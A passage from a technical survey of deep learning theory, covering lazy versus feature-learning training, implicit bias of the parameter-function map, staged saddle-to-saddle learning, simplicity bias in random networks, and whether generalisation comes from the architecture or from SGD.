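with random weights of typical size 1, chosen so that the output starts at 0. The kernel is the average of $a_i^2 + b_i^2$, about 2. With $n = 10{,}000$, all 20,000 weights contribute to the fit, so each needs to move by only about 0.005 and the kernel changes by about 0.0001. If the factor in front is $1/n$ instead, each weight must change by an amount comparable to its own size, and the kernel grows by about 41%. Width alone therefore does not make a network lazy. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes the same contrast in deep networks: shrinking the final layer in proportion to $1/n$ lets even infinitely wide ones learn features.

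The same survey repeats an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. The runs differed only in a multiplier on the output. The weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons when the multiplier was 0.1, but hardly moved when it was 30, even though the loss fell.

If the kernel $K$ is fixed, one can work out a network's inductive bias in advance. Under gradient flow with squared error, the part of the initial error along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. If the target consists mostly of such patterns, a lazy network can generalise from few examples. Otherwise, it may need far more data than a network whose kernel can change.

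Fixed kernels can still do some things people associate with large networks. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) trained kernel methods to infer a linear rule from a few input-output pairs and apply it to a new input. As the number of training samples grew, the methods first learned the average of the training rules, then a solution that also worked on new rules, and finally one that memorised the training rules. So this form of in-context learning doesn't require feature learning, although feature learning makes it more efficient.

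### Which regime real networks are in

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) states that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* calls linearised networks unrealistic because they cannot learn features and often lead to overestimates of how much data a network needs. Direct measurements also show the kernel changing. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) tracked the kernel's alignment with the target, which is high when the kernel links inputs with similar labels. In a two-layer linear network trained from the same start to the same loss, larger learning rates raised this alignment more.

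The kernel can also change early and then settle. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked it on ten training points while a vision transformer trained for 800 epochs. Most of the change came in the first 50 epochs, and after about 200 the kernel looked constant. Ten points is a small sample, but the result suggests that a network can pass through both regimes in one run. The order can also be reversed. In grokking, test accuracy jumps long after a network has fitted its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that this can happen when a lazy kernel fits the data but generalises poorly, and feature learning later finds a better representation.

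A single network can be in both regimes at once. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) discusses a theoretical analysis of two-layer linear networks and suggests classifying individual singular values of the learned matrix, rather than whole models, as lazy or feature-learning. The running example, $f(x) = a_1b_1x_1 + a_2b_2x_2$, can also be in both regimes if the first pair starts at $(10, 0)$ and the second at $(0.01, 0.01)$.

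Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new task, is the best candidate for lazy training in current practice, but the evidence is mixed. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the kernel as constant and uses it to predict how well fine-tuning will work. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) found that fine-tuning LLaMA 3-8B changed the weights by less than 1% overall, yet the kernel changed by an amount that depended on the task. Small weight changes are therefore weak evidence that training is lazy.

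*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared fine-tuned language models with their linear approximations using the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models that learned from worked examples (supervised fine-tuning). The kernel, measured on 256 samples, also changed much less under reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning was clearly not lazy in this comparison, which conflicts with the constant-kernel account. One possible reason is that the two supervised models had to learn long reasoning, a larger change than adapting to a single narrow task.

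Nguyen and colleagues also showed how an inherited kernel can slow later learning. They pre-trained small networks on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then continued training them with reinforcement learning. The more uneven the first dataset was, the less the kernel aligned with the labels of the rare digits and the longer the networks took to learn those digits.

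### How the map selects a solution

So far the map has changed how fast a model learns. It can also determine which of many perfect fits gradient descent finds. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a diagonal linear network, which computes

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d, \qquad w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2 .$$

It can express exactly the same functions as an ordinary linear model with weights $w_i$. All the $u_i$ and $v_i$ start at the same value $\alpha$, so training begins at the zero function whatever $\alpha$ is.

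Suppose the only training example is $x = (2, 1)$ with $y = 2$. Any weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fit it perfectly. Of these, $(0.8, 0.4)$ has the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights), and $(1, 0)$ has the smallest L1 norm (the sum of the weights' absolute values).

An ordinary linear model that starts at zero always finds $(0.8, 0.4)$, because every gradient is a multiple of the input $(2, 1)$. In the diagonal network, each $u_i$ and $v_i$ changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. Solving the equations gives

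$$w_1 = 2\alpha^2\sinh(8s), \qquad w_2 = 2\alpha^2\sinh(4s),$$

where $s$ rises from 0 until the example fits. If $\alpha$ is large, $s$ stays small. Since $\sinh z \approx z$ for small $z$, the weights keep the ratio 2:1, as in the ordinary model. If $\alpha$ is small, $s$ has to become large, and the first weight outgrows the second exponentially.

| Starting value $\alpha$ | Final $w_1$ | Final $w_2$ |
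|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

Woodworth and colleagues proved the general result. If gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one that minimises

$$Q_\alpha(w) = \alpha^2 \sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2} .$$

For small $z$, $q$ grows like $z^2$, so a large $\alpha$ favours a small L2 norm. For large $z$, it grows like $|z|\log|z|$, which is close enough to $|z|$ that a very small $\alpha$ favours a small L1 norm, a bias that no fixed kernel can produce.

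This difference affects how many examples are needed to generalise. If only $r$ of $d$ inputs affect the target, the L1 solution needs on the order of $r\log d$ examples and the L2 solution on the order of $d$. With 1,000 inputs of which five matter, that is about 35 examples against 1,000, up to constant factors. The L1 solution's advantage depends on the target having few relevant inputs.

Getting close to the L1 solution can require extremely small starting weights. In the example above, $\alpha = 0.01$ is enough because one input is twice the other. If the constraint is instead $1.1w_1 + w_2 = 1.1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ gives roughly $(0.71, 0.32)$, still far from the L1 solution $(1, 0)$. Reducing $w_2$ to 0.01 takes an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-11}$. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this is why experiments have had trouble demonstrating the rich limit. Networks with ordinary starting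 weights probably lie between the two extremes.

The ordinary and diagonal models can represent the same functions, use the same data, loss and optimiser, and both start at the zero function, so their different solutions come from the map. The solution also depends on $\alpha$, even though $\alpha$ only selects a point on the zero function's fibre. The optimiser affects the solution too, and some optimisers are designed to correct for the map.

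### Critical points that the map creates

A critical point is a parameter vector at which the gradient is zero. Since $\nabla_\theta L = J^\top\nabla_f\ell$, this can happen even when $\nabla_f\ell$ is not zero. At the origin of the two-weight model, $\nabla_f\ell = -1$, so increasing the output would reduce the loss, but both entries of the Jacobian are zero. The model $wx$ represents the same function at $w = 0$, but its gradient there is not zero.

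Trager and colleagues call a critical point pure if its function is also critical for the loss in function space, and spurious if only the map makes it critical. When the loss in function space has no critical points except global minima, as in this example, every critical point in parameter space that is not a global minimum must be spurious. Makridakis similarly points out that a local minimum in parameter space need not be a local minimum among the functions the network can express.

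Large networks have many critical points, where the gradient is zero, because they contain smaller networks. Suppose $3\tanh(2x-1)$ is the best fit that a single tanh neuron can achieve on some dataset. A network with two neurons can compute the same function by duplicating this neuron and splitting its outgoing weight into 1 and 2. The gradient for each parameter is then proportional to the corresponding gradient in the small network, which is zero. So the larger network also has a critical point, even if making the two neurons different could reduce the loss. Any other pair of outgoing weights that sums to 3 gives another critical point, so these points form a line.

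Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari discovered this construction in 2000, and *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended it to convolutional kernels and attention heads. Under mild conditions, these embedded critical points are saddles.

They also proved that gradient flow can keep a wide network behaving like a narrow one. If two neurons have the same weights, their gradients are equal, so they stay identical throughout training. In a ReLU network, two neurons whose weights are proportional, with a nonnegative factor, stay proportional. These sets of parameters are called invariant manifolds because a network that starts on one never leaves it. Random starting weights almost never lie exactly on an invariant manifold, but training can bring them close to one.

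### Learning in stages

In saddle-to-saddle learning, a network moves near an invariant manifold towards a saddle, stays there for a while, and then leaves along another manifold on which it has one or a few more effective units. The loss curve shows plateaus separated by rapid drops. Zhang, Saxe and Latham measure the complexity of a solution by the number of units (neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads) it needs. A more complex solution has more kinks in a ReLU network and a higher rank in a linear network.

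Two copies of the running example are enough to produce stages. Let $f(x) = a_1b_1x_1 + a_2b_2x_2$, with all four weights starting at 0.01, and use the loss

$$\tfrac12(1 - a_1b_1)^2 + \tfrac12(0.25 - a_2b_2)^2 .$$

The first product reaches half its target at time 4.6, and the second at 15.6. At time 6.9, the first is 99% learned and the second barely 1%. Between the two transitions, the parameters pass close to the saddle where $a_1 = b_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = b_2 = 0$, and the loss stays near 0.031. In an ordinary linear model, both weights get halfway at about time 0.7, so there are no such stages.

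Zhang, Saxe and Latham proved a general version for two-layer linear networks. The strength of each component of the task is a singular value of the correlation between inputs and outputs. If the starting weights have size $\varepsilon$ and the two largest singular values are $s_1 > s_2$, then when the weights for the first component reach order 1, all others are still of order $\varepsilon^{1 - s_2/s_1}$. In the example, this is $0.01^{0.75} \approx 0.03$, the size of $a_2$ at time 4.6.

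A simplified form of attention, without the softmax, learns in stages for a different reason. Its early growth roughly follows $dv/dt = v^2$, so a head that starts larger increases its lead over the others. If one head starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the second is still below 0.02 when the first reaches 1. Simulations confirmed the different predictions that follow for attention and linear networks. Adding heads shortens the plateaus in attention because the largest starting values are closer together, but widening a linear network has little effect. Making all the singular values equal removes the later plateaus in a linear network and only shortens them in attention.

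Large random starting weights generally don't produce staged learning, because they lie far from the invariant manifolds. Tanh networks with small starting weights probably don't either, because their early growth does not lead to a manifold with one effective neuron. The analysis covers only two-layer networks, and its extension to deeper ones is partly conjecture. For the first stage in deep networks, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that when gradient descent leaves the saddle at the origin along the optimal direction, the largest singular value of layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other, or at least twice as large at layer 16.

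Ziyin, Xu and colleagues go further in *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory*, proposing that the breaking and restoring of symmetries is the general cause of staged learning. For large transformers, this remains a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the connection between specialising attention heads and saddle-to-saddle dynamics is not yet fully established in realistic models. A sudden drop in the loss would not establish it, because many attention heads changing gradually can together produce a sharp transition.

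## Which functions random weights tend to produce

Even before any data arrive, the parameter-function map makes some functions far more likely than others. If $p(\theta)$ is the distribution from which one draws the parameters, the function prior gives a function $f$ the probability

$$P(f) = \int_\Theta \mathbf{1}[F(\theta) = f]\; p(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[F(\theta) = f]$ equals 1 if $\theta$ computes $f$ and 0 otherwise, so $P(f)$ is the share of random draws that land in the fibre of $f$.

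In the running example, draw $a$ and $b$ uniformly from $[-1, 1]$ and ask how often the slope $ab$ lies within $t$ of zero. Let $u$ be the size of $a$. If $u \le t$, any $b$ will do. Otherwise $b$ must lie within $t/u$ of zero, which has probability $t/u$. Averaging over $u$ gives

$$P(|ab| \le t) = t + \int_t^1 \frac{t}{u}\,du = t\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{t}\right).$$

For $t = 0.01$ this is 5.6%, compared with 1% for a single uniform weight $w$. The slope's absolute value exceeds 0.9 in 0.5% of draws for $abx$ and 10% of draws for $wx$. Adding more factors strengthens the effect. A product of three such weights is within 0.01 of zero 16% of the time, and a product of ten is within 0.01 of zero 98% of the time.

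The prior also depends on $p(\theta)$. If the weights range over $[-10, 10]$ instead of $[-1, 1]$, both models have a slope within 0.01 of zero in about 0.1% of draws. A biased prior doesn't necessarily favour simple functions. The number 1 has a shorter description than 0.0137, but with weights in $[-1, 1]$, slopes near 1 are the rarest in $abx$.

### The Boolean sampling experiment

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the function prior of their seven-input ReLU network by drawing parameters at random and counting how often each of the $2^{128}$ possible truth tables came up. They took $10^{10}$ draws from one parameter distribution and $10^7$ from each of several others.

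If all truth tables were equally likely, the chance of seeing any table twice in $10^{10}$ draws would be about $1.5 \times 10^{-19}$. In fact many tables came up repeatedly, and some very often. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the tables by frequency, the table at rank $r$ had a probability close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r},$$

a form of Zipf's law, which also describes how often different words occur in a text. The formula gives the most common table a probability of about 1.1% and the thousandth about 0.001%. Changing the parameter distribution made very little difference to the curve. Extended to all $2^{128}$ tables, the formula implies probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because $10^{10}$ draws cannot measure probabilities much below $10^{-10}$.

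To see which tables were common, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each one as a string of 128 bits and measured its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm compresses a string by building a dictionary of the words that occur in it, and a repetitive string has a small dictionary. They averaged the number of dictionary words over a forward and a backward reading and multiplied the average by $\log_2 128 = 7$. A table that needs 12 words in each direction scores 84, and the two constant tables score 7 by definition.

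In a sample of $10^8$ random draws of the weights, every high-probability function had low complexity. The plot leaves out functions that appeared only once, because a single appearance can greatly overstate a function's true probability. The pattern also held for other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and the share of inputs whose label changes when a single bit flips.

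In larger networks, almost no function appears twice, so counting can't give the probability of each function. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process approximation to estimate the probabilities for a four-layer convolutional network labelling 1,000 CIFAR10 images. More probable labellings were again less complex, though this test used only 250 random draws and relied on the approximation.

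### The bound from algorithmic information theory

They had expected a pattern like this because of a bound that Dingle and colleagues derived for input-output maps in general:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b} .$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ is a computable stand-in for the Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the map and on the stand-in but not on $f$.

The reason for the bound is that a probable output has a short description. Suppose someone already has a program for the map. They can use it to work out the probability of every function and then assign short codewords to probable functions and long ones to improbable functions. A standard code gives $f$ a codeword of about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits, so a function with probability 1/1000 needs about 10. The program for the map plus the codeword is a complete description of $f$, so

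$$K(f) \le \log_2\frac{1}{P(f)} + K(\text{map}) + \text{constant}.$$

The upper bound on $P(f)$, the probability that random weights produce the function $f$, halves with each extra bit of complexity in $f$. A function can therefore be both probable and complex only if the parameter-function map itself is complex.

To use the bound in practice, Valle Pérez and colleagues list five conditions:

- The map has a short description compared with a typical output. The instructions for filling in a network's weights and evaluating it grow only logarithmically with the number of inputs $n$, while a truth table has $2^n$ entries.
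- There are many more parameter settings than functions, so that probabilities have room to differ.
- The number of possible functions is large.
- The map is nonlinear, since linear maps show no bias.
- The map does not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π. These have short programs, but a compression algorithm would score them as complex.

They call the last condition the least understood. As evidence that it holds, they note that no function in their sample had both high probability and high complexity.

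The first condition is doubtful for this experiment. It holds for large $n$, but with seven inputs no table needs much more than 128 bits, and a program that evaluates the network is probably longer than that on most universal computers. The ceiling would then be above 1 and rule nothing out. The support for a simplicity bias here comes from the sampling.

Replacing $K$ with Lempel-Ziv complexity introduces another assumption, because a compression algorithm may not find the shortest description. The constants $a$ and $b$ have to account for the difference. One more dictionary word in each direction lowers the upper bound on probability by a factor of $2^7 = 128$ if $a = 1$, but only by about 11 if $a = 0.5$. In both cases the conclusion is still that probability falls exponentially with complexity, but how steeply it falls has to be determined empirically.

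The bound is also only an upper limit, so a simple function can have a probability far below it. However, a random draw usually produces a function whose probability is close to the bound on a logarithmic scale. The bound does not imply that the map is biased, because it holds even when every function is equally likely, as Louis (2025) points out in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) also concedes that, although the bound implies that a biased map will favour simple functions, it does not explain why networks are biased.

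### Where the bias comes from

The source of the bias is visible in the simplest network, a perceptron with no bias term, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has two binary inputs, and both weights are drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero. With probability 1/4 both weights are negative, and the output is always 0. With probability 1/4 both are positive, and the output is 1 unless both inputs are 0. Otherwise the weights have opposite signs, and the perceptron computes one of four other functions, each with probability 1/8, depending on which weight is positive and which is larger in magnitude.

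Louis reports that, for perceptrons in general, the number of 1s in the truth table is equally likely to take any of its possible values. With seven inputs, the number runs from 0 to 127, so each value has probability 1/128. The constant function therefore has probability 1/128, the same as all the functions with 64 ones combined. Louis also cites a proof that in infinitely wide ReLU networks this bias towards unbalanced truth tables grows stronger with every added layer.

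De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a different bias, towards functions that are insensitive to their inputs. For very wide ReLU networks that sort strings of $n$ bits into two classes by the sign of the output, they calculated how many bits one must flip to change the class. With Gaussian weights, the network's outputs on different inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and similar inputs have nearly equal outputs. If the output has a typical size of 1, flipping one bit changes it by at most about $2/\sqrt{n}$. Successive changes add up like a random walk, so $h$ random flips change it by about $2\sqrt{h/n}$. This reaches 1, enough to reverse the sign, when $h$ is about $n/4$. In simulations the number was closer to $n/3$.

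Choosing the bits carefully takes fewer flips. De Palma and colleagues proved that the nearest string with a different class is on average at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi \ln n}}$$

flips away. For strings of 1,000 bits this is about 5 flips, and random flipping takes about 330. If one chose the function uniformly from all possible functions, the answers would be 1 and 2.

This result also shows that random networks do not favour every function with a short program. The parity function, which outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd, can be written in one line of code. But flipping any input bit changes its output, and its probability under the prior is exponentially small in $n$.

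### Weakening the bias

Even if each simple function is more likely than each complex one, a random network may still usually compute something complex, because complex functions are so much more numerous. The essay *A brief note on simplicity bias* warns against confusing the two statements. The number of strings with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each function has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, all the functions of complexity $K$ together have a probability proportional to

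$$2^K \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K} .$$

When $\alpha = 1$, the two exponentials cancel, and a random draw is equally likely to have any complexity. When $\alpha = 0.9$, the functions with complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those with complexity 20, even though each one is far less likely.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether this difference matters for learning. ReLU networks are unsuitable because their bias barely changes with the size of the random weights. A deep tanh network, however, becomes chaotic when its weights are large. Small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs can end up with unrelated outputs. The researchers used a ten-layer tanh network with 40 units per layer on the same seven-bit problem, and varied the standard deviation of the weights, $\sigma_w$, from 1 to 8.

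At $\sigma_w = 1$ the prior resembled that of a ReLU network, and the functions at each level of complexity had nearly the same total probability, as with $\alpha = 1$. At $\sigma_w = 8$ most draws produced complex functions, but the prior was still far from uniform. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times more likely than average. The average probability of a function is $3 \times 10^{-39}$, so even the simplest functions each had a probability of only about $3 \times 10^{-14}$.

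They then trained both networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the rest, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, the $\sigma_w = 8$ network made many more errors than the $\sigma_w = 1$ network. It typically learned functions more complex than the target, whereas the $\sigma_w = 1$ network typically learned simpler ones. On very complex targets, both did badly.

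In a further test they discarded every solution above a complexity limit. For a learner that picks uniformly among the functions that fit, the error rose steadily as they raised the limit. For the $\sigma_w = 1$ network, the error hardly changed once the limit was above the target's complexity, because the network rarely found the complex functions the higher limit allowed.

The same trend appeared on images. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR10 images generalised worse as $\sigma_w$ and the number of layers increased. For the digits, Mingard and colleagues also confirmed that a larger $\sigma_w$ shifted the prior towards complex labelings.

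This is the best evidence that the strength of the bias matters, because the prior changes while the architecture and the set of functions stay fixed. But larger starting weights also change the path of gradient descent, as the start at $(10, 0)$ did in the two-weight model, so part of the damage could come from training rather than from the prior. This evidence also doesn't settle whether trained networks follow the prior.

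### Activation functions and architecture

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of a network produce the bias. They evaluated two-input networks with random weights on a grid of points and treated each network's outputs as a greyscale picture. The picture is smooth if the function is simple and looks like noise if it is complex. They scored each picture by the average frequency of its component waves, the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The three scores agreed closely.

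Random ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU and Swish, behaved similarly, though complexity rose slightly with large weights or many layers. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply both with larger weights and with more layers. The rescaling symmetry explains part of this difference. Larger weights and biases stretch a ReLU layer's output without changing its shape, but they turn a tanh layer's gentle slopes into abrupt steps.

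Other components shift the prior too. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales internal values to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values by one another raised complexity, even with ReLU. Widening its layers let the network express more functions without changing what it usually computed.

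Teney and colleagues built a network to show that networks need not favour simplicity. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies with random strengths. All frequencies are equally represented, so its random functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the trained network is practically useless on new data.

The preference also showed up after training. One task was to add several whole numbers and decide whether the remainder after division by $M$ was in the lower half of its range. The answer alternates more rapidly as $M$ falls. ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly, but they generalised only for $M = 10$, not for 7 or 4. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once the researchers tuned a multiplier in front of the activation, and faster alternation required a larger multiplier. A follow-up, *Do We Always Need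 the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), found that learned activation functions beat ReLU on regression and tabular data. For image classification, the learned functions were smooth variants of ReLU.

There is less evidence for transformers. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, random weights, prompted it with one random token, and repeatedly took the most likely next token until they had a sequence of 100. The average Lempel-Ziv complexity of 1,000 such sequences was relatively low. Replacing the default GELU activation with ReLU lowered it further, and using tanh or sine raised it, much as in the simpler networks. They suggest that attention raises complexity because it multiplies internal values, while layer normalisation and residual connections lower it.

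But this experiment measures the complexity of one generated sequence, not of the whole function from inputs to outputs. Always choosing the most likely token can also make the model repeat itself, which would make the text compressible even if the function were complicated. The supplement to *Neural Redshift* cites a comparison by Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues, who found transformers more biased towards simplicity than LSTMs, an older type of sequence model.

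### Would any simple map do?

The coding-theorem bound applies to any map with a short description, so one can object that it shows nothing special about neural networks. For example, the map from a list of coefficients to the sign of the resulting polynomial at each point is very simple, yet high-degree polynomials are the standard example of overfitting.

The standard polynomial example is weaker than it looks because it usually fits $n$ points with $n$ coefficients. Only one polynomial with $n$ coefficients passes through those points, so a preference among functions can't affect the result. Preferences matter only when there are more coefficients than points. Wilson showed that a polynomial can then behave well, using a penalty that grows with the order of the term.

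The objection is right about the bound itself, however. Take polynomials of degree 500 with independent, normally distributed coefficients of equal variance, and label each input by the polynomial's sign. If the coefficients multiply the powers $1, x, x^2, \dots$, the sign changes only about 2.3 times on average between −1 and 1, by a classical formula of Mark Kac. If they multiply Chebyshev polynomials, another standard basis, it changes about 289 times. The two maps from coefficients to polynomials express exactly the same functions and both have short programs, so the bound barely distinguishes them. But random coefficients give nearly constant labels under the first map and rapidly alternating labels under the second.

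The best reply to the objection therefore depends on how strong the bias is, which has to be measured. The $\sigma_w = 8$ network has a simplicity bias of 25 orders of magnitude and still generalises poorly. Mingard and colleagues argue that ordinary networks are special because their bias is strong enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions. This claim is much more specific than the bound, and it could be false for a random polynomial or network. The direct evidence for the cancellation comes mainly from seven-bit functions scored by Lempel-Ziv complexity, and a different complexity measure would group the functions differently.

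*Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* takes the opposite position, that a bias towards simplicity before training is universal. Teney and colleagues' sine-wave network is hard to reconcile with this claim, at least if simplicity means low frequency.

### Which kind of simplicity

The experiments use several measures of complexity, which usually agree but sometimes conflict. Three functions of seven bits, all with very short programs, show how:

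| Function | 1s in the truth table | Single-bit flips that change the output | Terms in the smallest "or of ands" expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 of 128 | None | 0 |
| Copy the first bit | 64 of 128 | 1 in 7 | 1 |
| Parity | 64 of 128 | All | 64 |

All three functions have low Kolmogorov complexity. Entropy, the balance of 0s and 1s, separates the constant function from the other two but is the same for copying and parity. The last two columns put parity at the complex end, which fits the result of De Palma and colleagues. It is therefore too broad to say that networks favour functions with short programs. The theorems come closer to establishing that networks favour functions that rarely change when the input changes.

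Entropy alone does not account for the bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a smaller network on target functions with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and its errors still increased with the target's Lempel-Ziv complexity. But the network also generalised better than chance on some functions that had the maximum Lempel-Ziv score but weren't truly random, which suggests that it exploits regularities the compression algorithm misses. They left open which measure best captures the regularity of real-world problems.

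Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* that sensitivity is also an ambiguous measure, because a low score can mean either that a network prefers simple functions or that its outputs vary little. They studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with text, and measured the ratio between the models' sensitivity to coarse image features and their sensitivity to fine detail. When they made one model's activation functions smoother, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, indicating a stronger preference for coarse features. An existing measure of overall sensitivity stayed between 0.31 and 0.32.

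Another option is to define complexity relative to the learner. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as compression, counting the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to describe the labels given the model. The length of the model's description depends on the learning algorithm, which may have knowledge of the task built into it. This would explain why parity is complex for a ReLU network but simple for a programmer. But if "simple" means "easy for this network to learn", the claim that the network prefers simple functions is close to true by definition. To avoid this, one would have to fix the measure first and then test its predictions on functions or architectures that weren't used to choose it.

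## Whether generalisation comes from the map or from the optimiser

Random weights strongly favour some functions, but gradient descent finds a trained network's weights by fitting the training data. There are two competing explanations of why such a network also works on new data. One is that few interpolating parameters (those that fit every training example) generalise, but SGD is biased towards those few. The other, the volume hypothesis, is that parameters that generalise well fill most of the volume of interpolating parameters, so SGD would find them even without such a bias.

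To compare the two, one can draw parameters at random, keep those that fit the training set, and calculate their average test error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\bigl[\,\text{test error}(\theta) \;\big|\; \text{training error}(\theta) = 0\,\bigr].$$

If networks that SGD trains to a perfect fit have about the same test error as typical parameters that also fit the training data perfectly, the optimiser adds little to generalisation. The result could also be intermediate, with typical parameters of this kind doing far better than chance and SGD doing better still.

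Some researchers use "volume hypothesis" for a claim about single minima. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) starts from the fact that a minimum twice as flat in each of $N$ directions has $2^N$ times the volume, which makes training more likely to land in it. But a type of solution can also fill most of the space by having very many small minima. The experiments below concern the total volume of all solutions that generalise, not the volume around any single one.

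### Guess and check

Guess and check is the simplest way to sample interpolating parameters. It draws parameter vectors at random until one fits the training set perfectly. That vector is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior obtained by conditioning the function prior on a perfect fit.

The two-weight example shows what this procedure can reveal. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when $f(x) \ge 0.5$, and the only training example is $x = 1$ with the label "yes". Any slope of at least 0.5 fits. With weights drawn uniformly from $[-1, 1]$, a guess for $wx$ succeeds with probability 1/4. For $abx$ the probability is

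$$\tfrac12\bigl(1 - 0.5\,(1 + \ln 2)\bigr) \approx 0.077,$$

so guess and check needs 13 draws on average instead of 4. At a new input, $x = 0.8$, "yes" requires a slope of at least 0.625. Of the accepted draws, 75% answer "yes" for $wx$ and 53% for $abx$. If gradient descent starts near zero, takes small steps and stops as soon as it fits the example, the slope ends up barely above 0.5 in both models and the answer at 0.8 is always "no". The typical interpolating solution therefore depends on the map, and the optimiser's solution can be far from typical.

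Guess and check takes a huge amount of computation. If each guess matched a binary label with probability 1/2, fitting 16 examples would take about 65,000 guesses and fitting 32 would take 4.3 billion. Networks can need far fewer guesses when the labels follow a simple pattern, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

### Comparing SGD with a Bayesian sampler

In the earliest large test, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated two probabilities for the same functions, without using guess and check. One is $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S)$, the probability that a network trained by SGD to zero error on the training set $S$ ends at the function $f$. The other is the Bayesian posterior $P_B(f \mid S)$, which involves no optimiser.

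Across a series of standard networks and datasets, a function's Bayesian posterior probability correlated closely with the probability that SGD would find it. A tiny fraction of the functions had most of the posterior probability, and SGD mostly found these functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* concludes that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser" and is not the primary source of inductive bias. It treats the differences between optimisers as second-order effects.

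For realistic networks, however, researchers have to approximate the posterior. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation assumes infinitely wide layers and so doesn't apply to practical networks. The optimiser could also have an important effect even if SGD's probabilities correlate closely with the posterior's. When probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, SGD could choose some functions ten times as often as the posterior predicts and the correlation would still look excellent. If those functions generalised better, the average test error could fall a lot.

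### Tests with a few dozen examples

Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues named the volume hypothesis in 2022 and tested it with guess and check on real, finite networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) summarises their finding that guess and check and other simple gradient-free methods generalised about as well as gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the architecture is mainly responsible for generalisation and that any bias of SGD is secondary.

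Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and reached a different conclusion. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, to distinguish handwritten zeros from sevens after training on 16 images. For each method, they collected 2,000 networks that classified all 16 correctly. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, drawn uniformly from $[-1, 1]$, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. When they used standard, smaller starting weights, accuracy rose to 96.3% for SGD and did not change for guess and check.

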